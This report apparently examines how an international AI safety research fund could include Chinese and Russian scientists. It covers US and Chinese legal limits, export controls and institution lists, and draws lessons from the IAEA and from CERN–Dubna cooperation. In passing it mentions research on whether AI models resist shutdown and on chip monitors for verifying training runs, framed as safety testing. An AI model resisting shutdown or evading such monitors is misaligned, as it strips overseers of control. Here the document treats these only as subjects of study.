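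Congress has barred OMB from finalising this rule or a similar one until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated appeal, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has dropped the parts of its draft guidance that were based only on OMB's proposal, but AIBS reports that other agencies are adding parts of the proposal to their own policies.

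OMB argues that one rule for every agency would reduce security risks. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, predicted a "near-complete decoupling" of American and Chinese science and said OMB had given no detailed reason for so broad a ban. Nearly 500,000 people and organisations commented, according to *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of the comments and found at least 88% opposed. That result reflects only the views of people who commented, many of whom probably objected to other parts of the 412-page proposal.

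Congress can also cut off funding to an international body because of whom it admits. Laws from the 1990s forbid American payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO did so in 2011, it lost about 22% of its budget. No similar law covers China and AI, but a fund that depended on American money could lose it if Congress passed one.

The US-China science agreement would do little to authorize a joint AI safety fund. The two governments first signed it in 1979 and renewed it in December 2024 for five years, starting from August 2024. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so American officials would need a separate legal basis for the fund.

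A Chinese contribution could also cause trouble for American grantees. US universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. The State Department is cracking down on universities that accept money from foreign entities on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*.

### Whether scientists may take part

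American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague there, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to China. The engineer may need a licence unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

The rules largely exempt open science. They do not cover published information or the results of "fundamental research", which means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. An American and a Chinese researcher therefore do not need a licence to test whether published models resist shutdown and to write up the results.

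If the fund insists on keeping results private, they no longer count as fundamental research and lose the exemption. A sponsor may check a paper for patentable ideas or its own confidential information, but it may not forbid publication. The exemption also covers only the results of research, not the controlled technology used to get them. A joint team could publish its design for a chip monitor, but the American members might need a licence to show their colleagues a manufacturer's confidential chip plans.

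Secrecy can therefore reduce leakage while making Chinese participation legally harder. Losing the exemption doesn't always mean a licence is needed, since the rules control only some technology for China, but someone has to check each item.

Visas may also be an obstacle. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Remote work avoids the visa problem, but the export rules still apply.

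### Whether results and computing time may cross the border

A fund can share published papers anywhere, but computing time is harder to share. The United States requires licences to ship its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's rules of November 2026 also restrict renting them in overseas data centres. A fund that wants to give a Beijing team an account on a cluster of advanced chips should assume it needs a licence until the department confirms otherwise.

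Having the fund's own staff run the Chinese team's code is safer, because nobody in Beijing controls the chips, but it is not always lawful. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that training a model on behalf of a Chinese organisation could require a licence if the provider knew the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons.

### Whether money may reach a particular institution

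The United States keeps several lists of foreign institutions, and each has a different effect.

| List | Effect on a fund |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's Section 1286 list of research institutions | The Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves working with them |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology, and often ordinary items too |
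| Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies | No export ban by itself, but a warning to partners |
| Treasury's list of blocked persons | Americans may not pay them or deal with them at all without permission |

The Section 1286 list matters most to universities. The July 2026 update named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), and added the leading civilian universities Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. From the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon may not fund research that involves listed institutions, including through shared equipment or co-authored papers. The exemption for open research gives no protection from this ban, because the ban covers open research.

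A lawyer has to check the department as well as the university. The University of Pittsburgh's copy of the list includes the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, but only one centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, one of the experts in China's AI safety association. The US added another member of that association, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to the Entity List in March 2025, two months after adding Z.ai.

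Civilian agencies are moving the same way. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported in July that the NSF would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with restricted institutions and their employees. Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reported that the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. The reviews ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

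Congress has considered going further. In 2025 the House passed the SAFE Research Act as part of its defence bill. The act would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently worked with institutions tied to adversary countries, but negotiators left it out of the final law. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the next defence bill was still before Congress in October 2026.

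Universities often go beyond what the law requires. The University of Illinois advised its researchers to use "extreme caution" even in informal collaborations with listed institutions. A professor whose laboratory depends on federal grants may turn down a lawful, privately funded project with a Chinese partner because the harm from a mistake could far outweigh the project's benefits.

### China's own controls

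A Chinese scientist also needs permission from the Chinese side. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data, and institutions need not treat data as important unless the authorities have said it is. A log from training a small published model would probably be exempt, but one from a working Chinese data centre might not be.

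China's export rules cover technology transferred abroad through joint research as well as sales. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that nobody may export and others that require a licence. In 2020 it added several AI techniques to those requiring a licence, including some for speech recognition, text analysis and personalised recommendations. A method for checking training runs isn't obviously covered by these entries, but a method built on the confidential details of a Chinese AI chip might be.

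China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan for. It now covers "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could harm an institution's work if released. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law also extended protection to documents and data "related to national security and interests". A foreign partner cannot easily tell in advance what these phrases cover, and the Chinese scientist bears the personal risk. A fund should let the Chinese university decide what its staff may share and never press an individual for more.

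Since 2017, foreign non-profit groups that want to fund work in China have had to either register an office there or have a Chinese partner file each temporary project with the police. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes follow different rules, so a grant from a foreign university may be simpler than one from a foundation.

### Europe and Britain

Chinese institutions can join many projects under Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme until the end of 2027, but they normally have to pay their own costs. They may not join innovation actions, which develop products close to market. The European Commission can also restrict participation in individual calls for proposals to protect the EU's security or strategic interests, and it has done so for some AI and quantum topics.

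Britain has no equivalent of the Wolf Amendment. Chinese researchers coming to work on certain sensitive subjects need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, and a government team advises universities on risky partnerships. Ministers can also review and block some transfers of AI intellectual property under the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

European and British export rules exempt published information and "basic scientific research". The research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only work that is not mainly directed at a practical aim. Designing a tamper-evident chip monitor has an obvious practical aim, so the partners might need a licence for some of the technology they exchanged before publishing the design. Once published, the design would be free to share.

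### Russia

Russian institutions fail many of these checks. The US Treasury has blocked some of them, including, in August 2022, Skoltech, a technology university near Moscow. EU law bars EU and national public programmes from supporting Russian bodies that are more than 50% state-owned or under state control, a group that includes almost every leading Russian university. In October 2025 the EU also restricted AI and high-performance computing services to Russia, so even a grant of computing time with no money attached would be a problem.

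These rules mostly apply to institutions and named people. A Russian passport alone does not put a computer scientist at a university in Zurich under sanctions. The Russian government can also prosecute scientists in Russia for taking part in foreign organisations it has declared "undesirable", a label it gave Bard College in New York in 2021. The EU renews its economic sanctions on Russia every six months, so a peace settlement in Ukraine could quickly change what the law allows.

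### A grant to a team in Beijing

Suppose a team at a Beijing university asks a fund for $300,000 and 50,000 hours on advanced AI chips. The team wants to write software that records a training run, then invite other researchers to try to forge the record. It will use a small published model and publish everything.

If the team works at the Beijing Institute of Technology, the Pentagon may not support the project, and American participants could need licences for ordinary software and equipment. A team at an unlisted university would pass this check. It would then need its university's approval and, for a foundation grant, would probably have to file with the Chinese police. Its data should be exempt from the security assessment because it comes from a small experiment and contains no personal information.

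| Funder | The $300,000 | The chip hours |
|---|---|---|
| US agency | Barred for some agencies, unlikely for the rest | Very unlikely |
| European government | Rarely from the EU; possible from Britain after checks | Possible, but American chip rules may apply |
| Private foundation | Usually possible if the university is not under sanctions | Possible if the foundation's staff run the code; may need a licence |
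| International body | Depends on its charter and its members' conditions | Depends on where the chips are and who made them |

In the United States, the answer depends on which agency receives the application. NASA or the White House science office would need a certificate, and the Pentagon and the NSF would check their lists. CAISI faces no Wolf-style ban, but a direct grant to Beijing would be hard to defend before Congress. If OMB's rule took effect, an agency head would have to approve an exception. It would be more realistic for the agency to fund an American team that reads and attacks the published software.

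A British funder could make the grant after checking the university's military links and the technology involved. The EU would more likely invite the team to join a project using its own funding. Both would have to consider American law on computing time, because US export rules still apply to many American-designed chips after they leave the country.

A private foundation has the most freedom. An American one would have to show that the grant served a charitable purpose and meet the tax rules on foreign grants, but OMB's proposal would not cover its money. The foundation should still warn American scientists who want to join that partnering with a listed university could endanger their federal funding.

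An international body with its own legal status could set its own rules on grants, and its charter might protect it from some national laws, but others would still constrain it. An American employee, for example, would still have to obey US sanctions. A member government could also forbid the body to spend that government's contribution in China. The body could then pay a team there with another member's money, if it kept the contributions in separate accounts.

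Computing time is the hardest part of the request for every funder. The team could avoid most of the difficulty by testing the first version on chips it already owns, which should be enough for a small model.

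## Admitting rivals as full members: the Soviet Union in the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the strongest precedent for admitting a rival as a full member. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined when it opened in Vienna in 1957, paid dues, and sat on its board throughout the Cold War. The agency inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, so only a small part of its work resembles a research fund. But its history shows how a hostile member behaves and how long the other members may have to wait to benefit from including it.

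### Starting without Moscow

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other bomb material to a new agency. The agency would keep the material in a "bank" and distribute it for electricity, medicine and research. If the superpowers contributed enough, neither would have enough left for a surprise knock-out attack. David Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), notes that Eisenhower considered it an advantage that the plan could start without worldwide inspection. Fischer was an insider who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until the early 1980s.

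Moscow at first agreed to talk only if every second meeting dealt with a ban on using nuclear weapons, according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential account from 1956. In April 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that nuclear power stations produce material for bombs, so spreading the technology would make weapons easier to build. Molotov was right, and the American official Gerard Smith had to explain this to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. When the Soviets asked how Washington would prevent the spread, the Americans could only say that "ways could be found".

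On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would pursue the agency with or without Soviet participation. The Americans drafted a statute with Britain, Canada and France, and later with four uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. The eight planned to agree on the text, set up the agency and only then invite other countries to join.

The agency's purpose changed once the Soviet Union was out of the talks. Putting American uranium into a bank meant to shrink both arsenals made little sense if the Soviet Union kept all of its own. The drafters turned to a more modest "clearing house" that would match countries wanting nuclear supplies with countries willing to provide them. An allied club could run a clearing house but could not have carried out Eisenhower's original plan.

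### Why Moscow joined and what it asked for

In November 1954 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a weapons ban come first. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, in a form too diluted for weapons. The historian David Holloway, in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, concludes that it hoped for political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. The American decision to go ahead probably helped, because staying out would have left the Soviet Union with no say. But relations had also been improving since Stalin's death in 1953.

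The United States wanted international controls on a technology that was going to spread anyway. It also wanted to win friends among developing countries, to which both superpowers were offering research reactors. An American senator warned that if the Soviets took the lead in Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

In October 1955 the Soviet Union listed its terms for the agency. It wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to always have seats on the board, and it wanted the agency to report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It wanted any state to be able to join, which would have let in communist China. It also wanted financial decisions to need a three-quarters majority and inspectors to respect national sovereignty. The Soviet Union got the reports to the Security Council and a lasting board seat. It did not get China's admission or the three-quarters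 rule. The founders settled on a two-thirds majority for the budget instead.

The original eight had also annoyed countries that would have to follow rules they had not helped to write. In late 1955 the group invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join. In a talk summarised in VCDNP's *Inspectors for Peace*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich says that conflict between rich and poor countries marked the negotiations even more than conflict between East and West. India, often with Soviet support, led the opposition to strict inspections, which several developing countries compared to colonialism.

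### Dividing the board seats

The founders first considered giving countries votes in proportion to their contributions. According to the US State Department account, they dropped the idea because experts could not put a common value on the contributions. They also considered naming permanent members, but a country with a guaranteed seat might contribute little, and all eight wanted to be named.

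India's delegation found a formula that everyone could accept. It divided the world into eight regions and the 23 board seats into groups:

- Five seats went to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. Everyone understood these to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
- Five went to the most advanced country in each region that the top five did not cover. These were Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia.
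- Two went to other uranium producers, with Belgium alternating with Portugal and Czechoslovakia with Poland.
- One went to a supplier of technical assistance, which in practice meant a Nordic country.
- Ten went to countries elected by all the members.

Because the formula named no countries, it could still apply if the leaders in the field changed. It gave the Soviet Union a secure seat on the board, but only one vote and no veto. The board ran the agency, while the General Conference of all members could send back a budget but not rewrite it.

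The same formula would give China a secure seat in an AI fund, since it is one of the most advanced countries in the field. It would probably give Russia one too, as the leading country in Eastern Europe, even though Russia has little to offer on advanced AI. Founders who wanted China but not Russia would have to drop the regional seats.

Eighty-one countries approved the statute in October 1956. Within days Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising, and Israel, Britain and France had invaded Egypt. Enough governments still ratified the statute for it to take effect on 29 July 1957.

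### Six years of obstruction

The IAEA's bank of nuclear material never opened. The United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but almost none of it reached the agency. The Americans preferred to supply countries directly, because Congress could then choose who received the material. By the end of 1959 the United States, the agency's main sponsor, had its own nuclear agreements with 42 countries and had done more than the Soviet Union to bypass the agency.

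The board began badly. Many delegations had expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country, but the United States insisted on an American congressman, Sterling Cole. The board met 84 times in its first nine months. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said that the Cold War raged more violently there than at the UN itself. Fischer counts 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for the inspection division.

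In 1958 the United States gave the Soviet Union another reason to obstruct inspections by agreeing that Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, could check its own members' use of American supplies. The IAEA's inspectors would therefore stay out of West Germany, the country the Soviet Union distrusted most. Even the American member of the board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The Soviet Union now had little to gain from inspections, and it called them a spider's web to hold back developing countries.

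Soviet opposition slowed the agency but did not stop it, as the votes show.

| Year | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Board rejects a proposal not to set up an inspection division | 17 | 6 | – |
| 1960 | General Conference takes note of the first inspection rules | 43 | 19 | 2 |
| 1961 | General Conference confirms Sigvard Eklund of Sweden as director general | 46 | 16 | 5 |
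| 1963 | General Conference backs inspections of large reactors | 57 | 4 | 6 |
| 1965 | Board provisionally approves a fuller inspection system | 22 | 0 | 2 |

After Eklund's appointment in 1961, the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out of the hall and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters. The Soviet Union later supported Eklund for four more terms.

### The change in 1963

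In June 1963 the Soviet Union voted to extend inspections to reactors of any size. Emelyanov told a startled board that his country had always regarded inspections as the agency's most important task.

This change had causes beyond the six years of Soviet membership. According to Fischer, the two superpowers began looking for common ground after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In 1963 they set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They also had a growing reason to work together, because France had tested a bomb in 1960, China was close to doing so, and the Soviet Union feared that West Germany might be next. Even while it opposed the agency's inspectors, Moscow had shown this concern by requiring countries that received its reactors to return the used fuel.

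Membership did let the change take effect quickly. The agency already had inspectors, rules and a board that included both the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1965 the two countries each proposed a treaty to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and they gave the IAEA the job of checking compliance. The Soviet Union refused to accept Euratom's self-inspection as a substitute, so the final text required West Germany and its partners to accept the agency's inspections too. The treaty took effect in March 1970, and within a year the agency had agreed by consensus on a standard set of inspection rules. Moscow would probably not have accepted the same inspectors from an agency that belonged only to American allies.

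The United States and the Soviet Union then cooperated so closely that people compared the agency to joint rule by the two superpowers. Their cooperation on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons survived later crises. It also suited them, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the five countries that already had the bomb, including them, to accept inspections.

### Payments in roubles

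The IAEA has two main sources of money. Members must pay assessed dues, which cover staff, meetings and inspections. Voluntary contributions pay for most of the technical assistance the agency gives to developing countries. In 1958 it budgeted for $3,465,000 in dues and hoped for $250,000 in voluntary contributions.

The Soviet Union made its voluntary contributions in roubles that could not be freely exchanged for other currencies, so in practice the agency could spend them only on Soviet goods and services, such as equipment and training courses. In 1953, the Soviet Union had pledged 4 million roubles, officially worth $1 million, to a UN aid programme. According to the *Aide Memoire on USSR Participation in the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance*, it explicitly restricted that money to assistance granted by the Soviet Union.

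Contributions in non-convertible currency complicated the IAEA's planning. The agency's *General Operating Rules* required the director general to list separately the projects he expected to pay for in convertible and in non-convertible currency. According to the IAEA's record of a 1980 meeting, the delegate from Zaire complained that a large part of the available funds was in inflexible, non-convertible currencies. When the rouble lost much of its value in 1992, the agency's resources for technical assistance fell sharply.

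Contributions of computing time are the modern equivalent of the Soviet Union's rouble contributions. Suppose a government pledges $20 million in credits on its own country's cloud services, but the fund's projects can use only $5 million of them. The pledge would be announced as $20 million but would be worth at most $5 million to the fund. This could happen with American technology companies as easily as with China. The fund should value such gifts at what it would otherwise have paid for the computing time it can use, and should not give extra votes for the rest.

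### China outside and inside

China, by comparison, stayed out for the agency's first 26 years. The government in Taiwan held the Chinese seat until 1971, and the Soviet Union and its allies challenged this at every General Conference. The board then recognised the People's Republic, following a similar decision by the UN. Beijing now had the right to join but did not apply until 1983. It became a member in 1984.

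China's behaviour as an outsider gave other countries good reason to want it in the IAEA. It tested a bomb in 1964 and denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower attempt to keep a monopoly. Around 1980 it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design, and in 1983 it secretly agreed to build a reactor in Algeria.

When China joined the IAEA, it announced that it would require agency inspections of its nuclear exports. In 1988 it agreed to let the agency inspect some of its own civilian plants, and in 1992 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had denounced. But in 1991 it sold Iran uranium that neither country reported to the agency at the time. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets for uranium enrichment machines at a site closed to IAEA inspectors.

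China's clearest improvement on nuclear exports came 12 years after it joined the IAEA. In May 1996, after the United States had threatened sanctions over the magnets, China promised not to help any nuclear plant closed to inspectors. The next year it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. In return, Washington moved to put into effect a nuclear trade agreement the two countries had signed in 1985.

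Membership probably had some effect, because it gave China a standard to sign up to and officials who understood it. But sanctions and trade explain the timing of the 1996 and 1997 promises much better than membership does. China also joined when it was opening its economy and wanted foreign reactors, so those aims could explain both its membership and its greater caution. Both the Soviet Union and China improved their conduct when their interests changed, and the agency then gave them a practical way to cooperate.

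China's late entry also shows that founders do not have to admit a rival at the start. The agency operated without China for a generation and later gave it a secure board seat. But by then China had spread some of the knowledge that the agency was trying to contain.

### Counting uranium and paying for knowledge

IAEA inspectors can compare the uranium and plutonium in a plant with the operator's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991. A safety fund produces knowledge, which anyone can copy without creating a discrepancy for inspectors to find. No inspector could check that a member had used a method for controlling AI agents only to make them safer.

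The IAEA's early history also shows how sharing knowledge can lead countries to reveal too much. In August 1955, while the agency was still under negotiation, the UN held a conference in Geneva with about 1,500 delegates. Countries competed to show how much they could declassify. France published how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, a necessary step in making many nuclear bombs that had until then been a closely guarded secret. A universal AI fund could create similar pressure, with each country's scientists trying to impress the others. The fund's staff would have to review results before conferences as well as before publication.

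The superpowers were also in a different position from the United States and China today, because both already had the bomb and the agency inspected mainly other countries. With AI, the countries that most need to adopt safety methods would be the fund's two largest members. If Washington and Beijing copied the 1960s bargain exactly, they would agree to restrain everybody else, which would do nothing about the risk from their own laboratories.

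A fund would have an easier task than the IAEA in one respect, because it wouldn't need to send inspectors into anyone's plants, the part of the agency's work that the Soviet Union resisted most. The IAEA's scientific work is a closer parallel. The agency built a laboratory outside Vienna, despite strong Soviet opposition, and in 1964 approved a centre for theoretical physics in Trieste. For 30 years from 1958, a committee of leading scientists also advised it on its technical programmes. Emelyanov sat on the committee with Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb project, and the British physicist John Cockcroft. A fund could use a similar committee to choose grants, even while its members' governments were quarrelling on the board.

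### The case for a universal fund today

The best argument for a universal fund is that it would already exist when the rivals wanted to use it. Nobody in 1957 could have predicted the Soviet change of 1963. Washington and Beijing have now agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and they may one day want limits on advanced AI, which someone both sides trust would have to check. A fund that had spent years developing verification methods with engineers from both countries could help immediately.

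As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 20% chance that the two countries will agree to such limits, and that each year of delay in applying them adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a new body would take as long to set up as the IAEA did, 3.6 years, having a suitable one ready would reduce expected risk by 0.2 × 3.6 × 0.5, or about 0.4 points. That is slightly more than the benefit of a five-point rise in the rival's chance of adopting a safety method in the earlier two-bloc example. An allied fund that the rival could join later would keep part of this benefit, because staff and procedures would be in place, but the rival would not have helped shape the methods.

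A universal fund would also appeal to countries that belong to neither camp. Many of them will use AI systems they did not build, and WAICO, the body China set up in Shanghai, already offers them training and a seat. If the main safety fund included only Western countries and their allies, these countries might see safety testing as a Western trade barrier, much as India and others saw nuclear inspections.

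Finally, a universal body can keep working when relations between its members collapse. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant on 4 March 2022, according to an RJISSF discussion of Roehrlich's book. Russia was on the IAEA's board at the time. The agency could not make the troops leave, but in September it stationed its own experts at the plant, which would have been much harder for an organisation that Russia did not belong to.

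### Delay, politics and control

The universal fund's greatest weakness is that it would be slow to set up. The IAEA took more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech to agree on its first inspection rules. On the same timetable, a fund proposed today would open in the middle of 2030 and agree on its first important procedures in early 2034. AI could be radically different by then. Supporters can reply that a fund needs no treaty and could start as a foundation with a few million dollars. The Americans also avoided some delay by drafting the IAEA's statute with seven partners before the Soviet Union joined. But a small group that starts quickly would at first include only allies, so this reply partly concedes the case for an allied fund.

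Political disputes unrelated to safety would be hard to avoid. The IAEA argued for years about who should represent China. In 1977 its board voted 19 to 13 to give South Africa's seat to Egypt, officially because Egypt was the most advanced nuclear country in Africa, though its nuclear programme was very modest and it produced no uranium. The real reason was opposition to apartheid, a good cause but a political one. In an AI fund, the obvious dispute would be over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but which Beijing would want to keep out.

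The IAEA worked around that problem by continuing to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants, with Beijing's unspoken consent, after ending its aid projects there in 1972. A fund could likewise make grants to Taiwanese engineers without giving Taiwan a seat. Beijing might refuse to accept even these grants, so the founders should settle the question before China joins.

Members may also want the fund to pay for things other than safety. Developing countries joined the IAEA largely for help with nuclear technology, and the agency provided $2.3 million of this assistance in 1961. In 1965 it was spending only $354,000 on inspections. In the Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, Roehrlich argues that promoting nuclear energy was essential to the agency's legitimacy and success. The equivalent for an AI fund would be paying for training and access to AI, which could use up the budget and spread the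 capabilities that worry the founders. The fund would do better to help poorer members test the models they import, which would serve both their interests and safety.

The IAEA's record gives less support to the fear that a rival would steer the fund. The Soviet Union repeatedly lost important votes in the early years. In 1993 the board reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, with only China and Libya voting against. On 3 March 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China opposed. A single seat without a veto gave neither country control, although either could block action in the Security Council.

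China might have more support in an AI fund than the Soviet Union had in the IAEA. If all 29 of WAICO's founders joined a universal fund with 60 members, they would be one vote short of half. They wouldn't always vote together, but giving each country one vote would be risky for the fund's founders if they expected to provide most of the money. A smaller board with seats based on technical ability, like the IAEA's, would reduce that risk. Members could still learn about unpublished proposals, so sensitive projects would have to stay outside the universal fund.

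## Starting with allies and linking to outsiders: CERN and Dubna

A club of allies can keep its sensitive projects to itself and still work with a rival on particular tasks. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with the Soviet Union this way for three decades. The Soviet Union was never a member state, although people often say that both sides of the Cold War belonged to CERN. The Soviets had their own international laboratory at Dubna, north of Moscow, and the two laboratories traded scientists, equipment and time on their machines.

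### How there came to be two laboratories

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow, was the only communist one. The founders left the word "Europe" out of the membership terms, so other countries could in principle join.

Soviet physicists met CERN staff in August 1955 at the UN's Geneva conference on nuclear energy. A Soviet official later wrote in his memoirs that his delegation had informally asked to join CERN and that CERN's scientists had refused, according to *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* by Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto. CERN had decided to admit no new members for at least two years while it established itself. But French and Yugoslav physicists were encouraging Poland to consider joining, and Moscow suspected an attempt to split the Soviet bloc.

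That November, Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons, proposed a separate Eastern institute. He believed that the United States had orchestrated CERN and would exploit its results. He also doubted that paying dues would guarantee socialist countries access if "possible complications" arose. His plan included an agreement with CERN to exchange data and staff, so Moscow intended to cooperate with CERN before it had built the rival institute.

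Eleven countries signed the founding agreement of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna on 26 March 1956. Europhysics News lists them as Albania, Bulgaria, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, North Korea, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. They left "Eastern" out of the name for much the same reason CERN's founders had left out "Europe". Moscow also invited India and Yugoslavia, but neither sent delegates.

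The Dubna agreement came only seven months after the Geneva conference, so a country that a club turns away can organise an alternative quickly. But CERN's refusal was probably not the main cause of the agreement, because Vannikov's objections would have applied even if CERN had said yes, and the Soviet Union wanted to lead science within its own bloc.

### What each side gave and got

The exchange began with three Dubna physicists, who came to CERN for six months in 1960. The two laboratories renewed the arrangement in 1961, and two CERN researchers then went to Dubna.

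A much larger deal followed at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union was building an accelerator under its own control, outside the Dubna institute. In October 1967 the machine accelerated protons to an energy of 76 GeV, a world record and almost three times what CERN's accelerator could reach. Physicists could now study collisions they could not produce anywhere else. CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) dates CERN's agreement with the Soviet atomic energy committee to 4 July 1967, three months before the record.

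CERN promised to design, build and install two devices at Serpukhov, according to Europhysics News (1975). One extracted the proton beam from the accelerator, and the other separated out kaons, a kind of short-lived particle. In return, CERN's physicists could run experiments there. A joint team soon discovered that positively charged kaons become more likely to interact with protons as their energy rises. Later measurements at CERN and at Fermilab, the American laboratory, found the same pattern in related particles.

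The Soviet side also gained know-how. Mixed teams built and tested the separator, and in 1970 CERN's director-general, Bernard Gregory, argued that Soviet physicists had to work at CERN to learn how to operate it. An AI fund would have to count this kind of personal instruction as leakage, but CERN could be generous with it because the devices had little use outside particle physics.

Western export controls still applied to the shipments. CERN and Swiss officials sorted the equipment by origin and found 22 commercial components from France, Sweden, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States that needed checking. The European governments approved the export of theirs. The United States blocked a laser and similar equipment, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement.

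By the mid-1970s CERN was building a more powerful accelerator of its own, and it asked for better terms.

| Arrangement | What CERN gave | What the Soviet side gave |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange with Dubna, from 1960 | Six-month stays in Geneva | Six-month stays in Dubna |
| Serpukhov agreement, 1967 | Two major devices, and training in how to use them | Experiments at the world's most powerful accelerator |
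| Protocol to that agreement, 1975 | Access to its new accelerator | Access to Soviet accelerators; CERN also sought money and equipment |

The terms of each deal reflected which side had the better accelerator. CERN paid for access to the Soviet accelerator in 1967, when it was the best in the world, and asked the Soviet Union to pay once CERN's own accelerator was about to overtake it.

The United States moved more slowly, partly because it and the Soviet Union each insisted that exchanges of specialists and information be equivalent. Six Americans began the first documented long stay at Serpukhov in 1970. That year the head of the US National Academy of Sciences, annoyed that Europeans and Soviets had been meeting without Americans, proposed a group that would plan future accelerators without Europe. The Soviet Academy refused to exclude Europe and kept its ties to both Europe and the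 United States. Allies who negotiate separately with China over AI safety could likewise find themselves competing for its cooperation.

CERN's experience is good evidence that a club can link to a rival to make discoveries. It is much weaker evidence that a link makes a rival more careful, because the world's safety did not depend on the Soviet Union adopting CERN's methods. The cooperation also survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but particle physics had few military uses that either side feared, and cooperation on AI safety research would be more likely to break down in a crisis.

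In a Serpukhov-style deal on AI, each side would provide what the other lacks. An allied fund could supply software and engineers for testing whether AI agents accept being shut down. A Chinese laboratory could run the tests on a model before releasing it, and both sides could publish findings they had agreed on beforehand. Neither side would need a vote in the other's organisation.

### The break with Russia

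Russia became a large partner of CERN after the Cold War, under cooperation agreements from 1993 and 2019. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, including several hundred from Dubna, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

The CERN Council, where the member states vote, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and barred new collaborations. Later that month it endorsed the management's suspension of all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. In December 2023 it decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. CERN (2023) gives the end dates as 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. CERN cut its relations with institutions, but scientists of Russian nationality could stay if they worked for an institution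 elsewhere. About 90 found new employers in Europe or the United States.

The break left CERN and its partners to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment. Scientists on the large experiments spent months transferring tasks and know-how to other institutes.

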